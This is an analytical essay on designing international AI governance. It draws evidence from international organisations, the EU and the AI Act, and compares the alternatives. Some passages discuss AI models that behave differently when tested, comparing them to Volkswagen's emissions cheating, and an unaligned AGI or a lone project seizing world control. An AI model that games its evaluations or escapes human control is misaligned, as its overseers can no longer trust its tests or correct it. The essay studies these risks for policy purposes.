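Anyone can pick a case to suit their view of international bodies, such as the Oil-for-Food scandal to show corruption or the recovery of the ozone layer to show effectiveness. Some political scientists have instead compared dozens of bodies. Few of these bodies regulate companies, so the results apply only indirectly to an AI authority. The European Union does regulate companies, but it is a single case with unusual members.

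### Independence on paper and in practice

Officials who escape government control might become lazy or self-serving, or they might be free to do their jobs. Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) examines which is more common, using ratings of 53 international bodies by the governments of Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark. The fullest ratings covered whether a body achieved its goals, spent its money well and responded to the people it dealt with.

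Lall scored each body's independence out of six. A body gained points if its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda for its governing board. It also gained points if the board decided by majority instead of unanimity, and if the body got some of its money from non-government sources. He scored each body twice, once from its written rules and once from its accounts and what its leaders told him about actual practice.

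The scores for independence on paper and independence in practice differed for almost four fifths of the bodies, and only independence in practice was clearly linked to better performance. Each extra point of independence in practice was associated with an average performance rating about 0.11 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. Together with a body's age, staff numbers and field offices, independence in practice accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings. When independence on paper was used instead, these factors accounted for 3%.

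Two UN food agencies in Rome illustrate the difference. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme have nearly the same members, about 4,000 staff each, and rules that give their officials considerable freedom. But at the FAO, committees of government delegates write the main policies, and decisions almost always need consensus, even where the rules allow a majority vote. Food-exporting countries blocked the FAO's 1946 plan for a world food reserve because they feared lower prices. World Food Programme officials draft their own plans, and during the Cold War they pushed through projects in Soviet allies such as Cuba and Vietnam despite American opposition. Among 50 bodies that Britain or Australia had rated, the World Food Programme came eighth and the FAO fifth from the bottom.

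Governments may find ways around safeguards such as fixed terms and capped contributions, even if a treaty contains all of them.

The study's findings may not apply to an AI regulator, because more than three quarters of the bodies work on development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. A vaccine programme gives governments something they want, while an AI regulator would often stop them from doing something they want. Governments may also leave successful bodies alone, in which case good performance would cause independence rather than result from it. Lall tried to rule this out by using the technical difficulty of a body's work to predict its independence. The result held, but he advises caution because technical work might affect performance directly.

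People who work at international organisations tend to agree with him. In a survey summarised in Rose Hadshar's *Lit review of some international organisations* (2026), they thought bodies with independent secretariats were better at solving problems and bodies that needed consensus were worse. But officials have an interest in saying they should have more freedom.

### Allies outside government

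An international body's staff can rarely defy a government on their own. Lall found that bodies with more independence in practice tended to have close partners that shared their aims, such as charities, companies and other agencies. These partners can lobby governments, embarrass them or provide money that governments withhold. But more than half of the FAO's partnerships were purely symbolic.

His later book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), compares four health bodies. The World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme have a lot of independence on paper and little in practice. The reverse is true of Gavi, which pays for vaccines, and the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Both have campaigners on their boards and lobbyists in donor capitals. Friends of the Global Fight, for example, brought together 18 senators from both American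 parties to write to the Trump administration in support of the fund.

Such allies could be dangerous for an AI regulator. Gavi's advocates include Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which make vaccines. If an AI regulator relied on the largest AI developers to protect it from governments, it would have no protection from the developers themselves. Universities, consumer groups and smaller firms would be safer allies, although they have less money.

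Technical work also protects officials from government interference, because governments cannot follow it closely. In 2007 the Global Fund's board wanted to publish the documents of the experts who review applications. The staff and the experts resisted together, and the experts' assessments stayed secret. Such secrecy may stop ministers from favouring their allies, but it also makes bad decisions harder to challenge. Lall argues that effective bodies tend to have stronger accountability mechanisms, so good work probably does not require secrecy.

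### Failure without bribes or pressure

Independent officials can still do great harm. In a 1999 article, the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore explained how experts can defeat the purpose of their own organisation without taking a bribe or giving in to a government. Officials have authority because they follow impersonal rules and know more than outsiders. Over time, they may treat the rules as the goal or apply one formula to very different countries. Small exceptions may also become normal.

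Their later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), examines the UN's failure in Rwanda. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the peacekeepers, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to kill Tutsis. He intended to seize the weapons, but officials at headquarters told him not to because that would exceed his mandate. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the officials had come to see consent and neutrality as the essence of peacekeeping, and judged Rwanda by those rules. Governments share the blame. Few wanted to risk their soldiers after American deaths in Somalia in October 1993, and the Security Council cut the force after the killing had started.

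An AI office could fail for similar reasons. Suppose its rulebook lists 40 dangerous abilities to test for, and an inspector suspects that a model has one that isn't on the list. If her managers judge her by how many tests she completes on time, she may well pass the model anyway.

Barnett and Finnemore chose cases of failure, so their work cannot show how common such failures are. Lall concludes that government interference does more damage than wayward officials, at least among the bodies he studied.

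### Bodies that lie idle or die

A world authority might also achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 economic organisations that had promised free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. About 52% were alive, 10% were effectively dead, and 38% were "zombies" that kept operating without making progress. Gray measured progress by comparing members' trade with the amount predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and their shared languages. An active organisation whose members traded less than predicted counted as a zombie.

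The measure is crude, because an organisation would count as living if its members traded exactly as much as predicted, even if it had contributed nothing. It can also miss work outside trade. West Africa's economic community, for example, did little for trade but became a respected peacekeeper. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray adds a category for change and compares each body's activity with its own past.

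Living organisations tended to have secretariats with real power and headquarters in cities where people wanted to live. Gray had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the hardship pay that American officials receive in each city as a proxy. The Caribbean trade body, for instance, struggled to fill senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana, which had become poorer and more violent since the body's early years. Even in a pleasant city, an AI regulator could lose its best recruits to developers that paid far more.

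More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations*. Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals speed up an organisation's death, but that the exit of a dominant regional power can prompt reform. An American exit from an AI authority would probably be harder to survive than the exit of a regional power.

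### The European Union as a regulator

*Measuring International Authority* (2017), by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their co-authors, measures how much authority states handed to 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010. It scores how much power members give to independent officials and judges, and how far they give up their vetoes over joint decisions. The EU stands out for how much power its independent officials and judges hold. But the scores are based on written rules, which Lall found to be a poor guide to practice, so the EU's record matters more than its score.

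The EU began with an authority over coal and steel. A 1951 treaty put both industries in France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg under a High Authority of nine members, who could not take orders from any government. It could fine companies, and companies could challenge its decisions in a new court. But it needed the governments' agreement to use its most drastic powers. When coal sales slumped in the late 1950s, it asked them to declare a crisis so that it could limit production, and in 1959 they refused.

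The High Authority paid its costs from a levy on coal and steel production. This could be a useful precedent for AI, because neither a company nor a government could lawfully withhold the money over a decision it disliked.

In 1967 the High Authority merged into what is now the European Commission. The Commission can search a company's offices, block mergers, and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law. The EU's courts restrain these powers. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for shutting out a rival. Judges annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed their decision in 2024. By then the Commission had imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct. The courts did protect Intel, but the process took 15 years, and few AI start-ups could wait that long.

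The European Parliament approves each new Commission and can dismiss it. The threat of dismissal led the Commission to resign in 1999. Independent auditors check the EU's spending every year and publish unfavorable findings. They estimated that 5.6% of spending in 2023 broke the rules, a figure that includes honest mistakes. Since 2021, a European prosecutor has also been able to bring fraud cases in the courts of participating countries.

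None of this prevented a serious failure in regulating diesel cars. Volkswagen installed software that detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. National authorities in Europe approved the cars under EU rules, and American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. The EU later let the Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. AI models that behave differently during tests pose a similar problem.

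The EU seems to resist its powerful members best when the Commission can decide alone. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom that the German and French governments wanted. But finance ministers have to approve the main steps against countries that borrow too much. In November 2003 they declined to act against France and Germany, although both had broken the borrowing limit.

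### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

Most international documents on AI place no legal duty on companies. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) examined 13 of them, from bodies including the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The EU's AI Act was the only regulation among them. It binds companies directly, including foreign ones whose systems affect people in the EU, and people can rely on it in their national courts. In their recommendations, the OECD and UNESCO only ask governments to act.

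Developers of general-purpose models, which other firms build products on, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

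The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose the fines described earlier, which the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase. The Commission therefore has the powers of both an inspectorate and a regulator, but it does not license models, so a developer can release one without asking permission.

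About four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. It opened its case on Google's advertising business in June 2021 and did not impose the fine until September 2025. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

Much therefore depends on voluntary cooperation. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

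Critics say lobbying weakened the EU's AI Act before it passed. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the final Act does not treat them that way. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind such systems and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral, advised by a former French digital minister, had also argued against strict rules. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the compromise placed the heaviest duties only on the most powerful models.

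By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this does not prove capture, because the governments had their own reasons, such as wanting a European rival to OpenAI. But it resembles the shipping cases, in which companies gained influence through governments. The Parliament could push back because it shared lawmaking power, and the UN has no comparable elected body.

### The selection problem

States tend to give strong powers to a common body when they already agree and trust each other. Such a body may do well because of that agreement and trust, regardless of its design.

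Imagine ten groups of countries that trust each other and ten that don't. A trusting group has an 80% chance of solving its problem and a distrustful group has a 20% chance, whether or not it has a strong common body. Suppose that eight of the trusting groups and two of the distrustful ones create strong bodies. On average, 68% of the groups with strong bodies will succeed, compared with 32% of the others. A researcher who ignored trust would wrongly conclude that strong bodies more than doubled the success rate.

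George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested in 1996 that states often keep their treaty promises because they promise little more than they would have done anyway. Hooghe, Marks and Tobias Lenz argue in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019) that states accept broad, open-ended commitments more readily when their peoples share a sense of community.

The EU's success is open to this objection, since the EU admits only democracies with working courts and market economies. It has had more difficulty with members that changed after joining. Hungary's government began weakening the country's courts in the early 2010s, but the other members froze about €6.3 billion of its EU funds only in December 2022.

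Yet the founders of the Coal and Steel Community had little reason to trust each other. Germany had occupied France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg only a few years earlier, and France wanted the High Authority partly to keep control of German heavy industry. Their cooperation is mildly encouraging for rivals such as the United States and China. But West Germany was still under Allied occupation and wanted its sovereignty back, and the US government strongly supported the plan. Nobody has comparable influence over the United States or China today.

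Some of the evidence is harder to explain by differences in membership. The FAO and the World Food Programme have nearly the same members but perform very differently, though delivering food is a different job from advising on farm policy. Lall and Gray both controlled for how similarly members voted at the UN, and independence in practice was still associated with better results. The contrast between how the EU handles mergers and how it handles deficits also suggests that design matters, although governments care more about their budgets than about most mergers.

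### Which of the EU's supports exist worldwide

| What supports the EU | Is there a world equivalent? |
|---|---|
| A parliament that can dismiss the executive | No |
| A court that companies can use | Only in a few fields, such as seabed mining |
| National courts that apply its rulings | In some countries |
| Free elections as a condition of membership | No |
| A large market that can shut out offenders | Only if the biggest economies act together |
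| Independent auditors | Yes |
| A prosecutor for fraud | No |
| Foreign regulators that can expose its mistakes | Not for a body that covers every country |

A treaty could create a court for companies fairly easily, but finding national judges willing to enforce its rulings against their own governments would be much harder. Judges in EU countries usually enforce EU rulings, although in 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to enforce an order it opposes. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts without further legislation. An AI treaty could require every member to pass such legislation before joining, but Congress could still repeal it later.

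## How AI changes the risks, and how the alternatives compare

Most of the evidence on international bodies comes from fields such as shipping, banking, chemicals and nuclear material. AI differs from all of them. Some of the differences make a world authority look more dangerous than that evidence suggests. Others make it look more useful, or weaken national governments as much as they weaken a world authority.

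### Speed

Treaties are slow to negotiate. Government experts have met at the UN since 2017 to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In November 2026 they were still discussing a binding agreement, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

The delay matters more for AI than for most technologies because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If governments proposed a limit on training runs at the start of six years of talks, it might be nearly useless by the end.

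Governments can move faster when they are frightened. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued about nuclear tests for years, but in July 1963 they agreed in less than two weeks to ban all except underground tests. A serious AI disaster might have a similar effect, but a treaty written that quickly would be unlikely to set up a good appeals court.

The speed of AI development also adds to the pressure to let officials change the rules without a new treaty. National regulators face the same pressure, though a parliament can usually correct them sooner.

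### Knowledge in a few firms

Regulators in other fields also depend on companies for knowledge. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because it had too few specialists of its own. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

AI developers probably have an even greater advantage over their regulators, which makes capture easier. But this is a problem for national regulators too, especially in small countries. Suppose a good testing team needs 100 specialists. Twenty countries would need 2,000 to test models separately, while a shared laboratory might manage with 300. The shortage of experts is therefore a reason to share the tests, although a developer that misled the shared laboratory would mislead all twenty countries.

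### A larger prize

Control of the most capable AI systems might bring military or economic dominance, which control of the shipping agency could not. People would therefore have much more reason to bribe, threaten or steal from whoever held those systems.

It would also be harder to enforce the rules, because no penalty will deter a government that expects to become too powerful to punish.

### AI and lasting tyranny

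In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million people. The state had to pay its officers and keep them loyal. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

AI could remove this weakness. Software can monitor every telephone call at little cost, and a ruler with armed robots would not need soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Rulers also die, which is why Caplan thought succession so important. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could solve that problem too. A regime could record its aims in AI systems, keep many copies, and have the copies check one another for changes. The systems could enforce those aims long after the people who chose them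 had died. The essay is about what is technically possible, and much of it depends on AI that does not yet exist.

This is a strong argument against giving a world authority police powers, but a weaker one against letting it inspect data centres. National governments can also use AI to watch their own citizens, so the danger would remain without a world authority.

### Help for auditors and small states

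AI can also make officials easier to check. A program that compared thousands of Oil-for-Food contracts with market prices might have flagged the kickbacks within weeks. Small countries that cannot afford a team of engineers could use AI to find out who would gain from a long technical proposal.

UN staff warned about suspicious prices in some of the Iraqi contracts, but the Security Council's committee did not block the deals. Better detection would not have helped much unless governments had wanted to act. Auditors would also have to buy their tools, and an AI regulator that used a developer's model to examine that developer's other models would be relying on the company it was supposed to check.

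The advantage could disappear if AI became much more capable than the people overseeing it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of good government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Voters, judges and auditors can hold a central bank to account because, with some effort, they can understand what it did. Rost thinks better design could limit a superintelligent authority's tasks and help it survive a crisis, but he doubts that design could give people reasons they could understand for its decisions or any effective way to contest them.

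Rost writes about an AI that governs, but some of this would also apply to human officials who followed a superintelligent system's advice. Suppose a court, an auditor and a parliament each miss one abuse in three. If they work independently, all three miss the same abuse about 4% of the time. If they all have to rely on the system's own explanations to understand it, they may miss the same abuses, and the figure could rise to 33%.

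### The first AGI project as a world government

A world government might also appear without a treaty. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become one even if nobody planned it. By default, the project's governing board would decide what goals the AGI follows. The AGI could then help build better AI, which would speed up the research further. If this process, known as an intelligence explosion, went far enough, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. The project could still choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

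The argument has three main premises, and each is open to doubt.

The first is that alignment works, meaning that developers can make an AGI pursue the goals they choose. If they can't, the board will not rule the world, and the AGI might do so instead. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

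The second premise is that progress will be very fast. MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they say nobody knows how fast it would be or how long it would last. Shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results could slow it down. The speed determines how much a short lead matters. If AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubled every year, a leading project six months ahead of its nearest rival would be about 1.4 times as capable, compared with 64 times if capability doubled every month.

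The third premise is that rivals cannot stop the project in time. They could threaten war, steal the model, or cut off supplies such as the most advanced machines for printing chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that such threats might work against a project run by one government. The threats would work less well against a coalition, because its members would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. So although adding members makes a dictatorship inside the project less likely, it also makes the project harder for outsiders to resist.

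If each premise independently had a 50% chance of being true, the whole scenario would have a one in eight chance, which makes it doubtful but still far too likely to ignore.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up as a world government, because its home government could watch it and take control. They would still rather have elected governments in charge from the start. One reader objected online that elected leaders have never had the chance to seize so much power so quickly, and that they might use the AGI to benefit a small group, just as a company might. The reader wanted many people to train AI on their own small computers, though others doubt that this would be efficient enough to compete.

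The nearest precedent for a monopoly on AGI is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to conquer anyone, which is mildly reassuring. But it had only about nine bombs in 1946, and an AGI might be able to govern a city as well as destroy one, which a bomb cannot do.

### Regulating AI and owning it

A body that regulates AI can do much less harm than one that owns it. A corrupt director of a regulator could approve a dangerous model or refuse a licence to an honest firm, but would depend on governments to enforce the decision. A corrupt director of a body that owned an AGI could use it without needing governments to act.

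The international record also covers mostly regulators, lenders and aid agencies, and few bodies that owned a powerful technology. Intelsat did, but its satellites were of little use for controlling anyone. The Baruch Plan proposed an authority that would have owned the most dangerous nuclear plants, but it was never created.

Forethought's proposed project would own AGI. It would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, so those companies would help run the body that controlled AI. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those that would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI, but thinks the project's ability to pause would justify it.

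Forethought tentatively prefers this project to one run by the UN, which would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to set up and vulnerable to Security Council deadlock. It also admits to worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, especially compared with well-regulated private companies.

### Company self-rule

An imperfect world authority would still be worth having if it governed AI better than the alternative, which at present is mainly the companies themselves. The same tests apply to both: who can capture the arrangement, who has a say, where people can complain, and how easily anyone can undo a mistake.

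On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

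The outside auditor is the most useful part, but the accord does not name a common auditor or require a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. So a company can choose who examines it. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

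The accord could gain some legal weight later. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. A judge in a negligence case might then ask why a developer had no outside auditor. This would help people who had already been harmed and could afford to sue.

Companies can change voluntary rules whenever they like. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic announced the change openly and may have been right that pausing alone would achieve little. But a promise that lapses under strong competition doesn't protect the public when it most needs protection.

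### National regulation

National regulators have stronger tools. A parliament can pass a binding law, a court can overturn an unfair decision, and voters can remove the government responsible. The EU's AI Act gives many of these protections to people across several countries.

The American government has chosen a lighter approach. A 2026 White House proposal would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it when AGORA collected the text in July. In August, large developers met officials at the White House to discuss the rules for frontier models, but the government kept its rulebook private and smaller laboratories were unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September, a group of organisations asked the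 administration to publish its framework so that Congress and the public could oversee it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

This doesn't prove capture, and some details of how the government tests models for cyberattacks should probably stay secret. But a small developer cannot object to a rule it has not seen. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads the administration's "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief may know a lot about foreign threats, but his job does not usually involve explaining decisions in public.

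National regulation also leaves out foreigners. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote on how it regulates developers whose models they use. They can ask their own governments to restrict these models, but that would not protect them from an accident in an American laboratory.

### A US–China arrangement

The United States and China could achieve a lot by themselves, because they have most of the world's AI computing power. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).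 Xinhua reported that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control.

VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It therefore has no definitions, inspections or penalties, and each side can decide for itself what counts as involving a person.

Two rival powers can make a stronger agreement. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking the treaty. A similar agreement on AI between the United States and China would be fairly hard for companies to capture because the two governments are rivals. But it would be unfair to the roughly four fifths of the world's people who live in other countries. They would have nowhere to complain if the two powers agreed on lax rules or kept the best systems for themselves.

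### Open global investment

In 2025, Bostrom proposed another alternative, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, probably in the United States, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares. The host government would set the safety rules and promise not to seize the company. Bostrom presents this as a temporary arrangement, and thinks it would be more realistic than a UN project because it relies on familiar property law. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* suggests that open global investment could start within months, while a joint international project would take years.

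Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans alone owned AGI, in equal shares, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it and the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). Bostrom estimates that stock ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

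This is a small advantage over a very unequal alternative. If only the nine founding countries of Forethought's coalition had votes, with each country's influence proportional to its equity and shared equally among its people, the coalition would score about 0.94 by the same method. A body in which every person had equal influence would score 0.

A share of the profits also need not bring an equal share of control. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If a company issued a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes with about 0.1% of the stock. Bostrom offers the figures only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread, but the published comparison still concludes that the host government and the heads of the laboratories would control the project.

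Wide ownership could also encourage capture. Bostrom wants political and business leaders to invest because they would then oppose any attempt to seize the company, but the same investments would give them a reason to oppose strict safety rules. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward laboratory leaders and early investors for increasing the danger. Bostrom replies that nobody pays a tax for doing so now, and that it might be wrong to punish people later for following today's incentives. He accepts that governments could raise taxes on AI profits, though not to nearly 100%.

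### How a world regulator compares

A world regulator with a narrow task and a proper court could be fairer than these alternatives, but it would be hard to change.

| Arrangement | Capture | Fairness | Redress | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-rule | Companies choose their own auditors | No outside say | Lawsuits after harm | Easy, including for good rules |
| National regulation | Varies by country | Foreigners have no vote | Good where courts are independent | Good where elections are free |
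| US–China arrangement | Each side watches the other's firms | Most people have no say | None so far | Either side can leave |
| Open global investment | Officials may own shares | Votes follow wealth | Mainly for shareholders | Hard, because it protects owners from seizure |
| World regulator | Many governments to persuade, few people watching | Depends on the voting rule | Only if the treaty creates a court | Hard, because members must agree |

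How long a failure lasts can matter more than how likely it is. Suppose a national regulator has a 40% chance of going badly wrong, and voters fix it after five years. A world regulator has only a 10% chance of going badly wrong, but its members take 30 years to agree on a reform. On average, the national body would produce two years of bad regulation (0.4 × 5) and the world body three (0.1 × 30). If the world body's treaty expired after ten years unless members renewed it, and they chose not to renew it when the regulator was bad, its average would fall to at most one year.

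These figures are invented and leave out the damage AI itself might do. Someone who thinks only a world regulator could prevent a catastrophe would accept many extra years of bad rules. That person would worry about an expiry date, because a good regulator could also lapse if its members quarrelled.

### What the public trusts

In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Pew did not ask about the UN or a world regulator.

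The answers may reflect people's opinions of each government more than its AI rules. More people trusted the United States than China, although China has had binding national rules on generative AI since August 2023 and the United States had no comparable federal law. They could have good reasons, since China's rules also require AI to uphold "core socialist values", but few of them are likely to have compared the laws.

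For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), the political scientists Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli described a world government in different ways to random groups of people in 17 countries. Support was higher when they described it as democratic and limited to global issues. Most people favoured that version in nearly every country, but not in the United States. The result suggests that people care about the limits on a world authority, and that it would face the most opposition where many of the leading AI companies are based. The study doesn't show how people would vote if a real treaty raised their taxes or closed a local data centre.

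The public does not seem to trust companies much either, judging by how many American voters said an AI group's support would put them off a candidate.

None of these surveys can show which body deserves to be trusted. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* that we should aim to trust the trustworthy, not to increase trust in general. To do that, people need evidence they can check. A regulator that published its mistakes might become less popular, just as the EU's auditors give the EU's critics new material every year, but outsiders could better judge whether to believe it.
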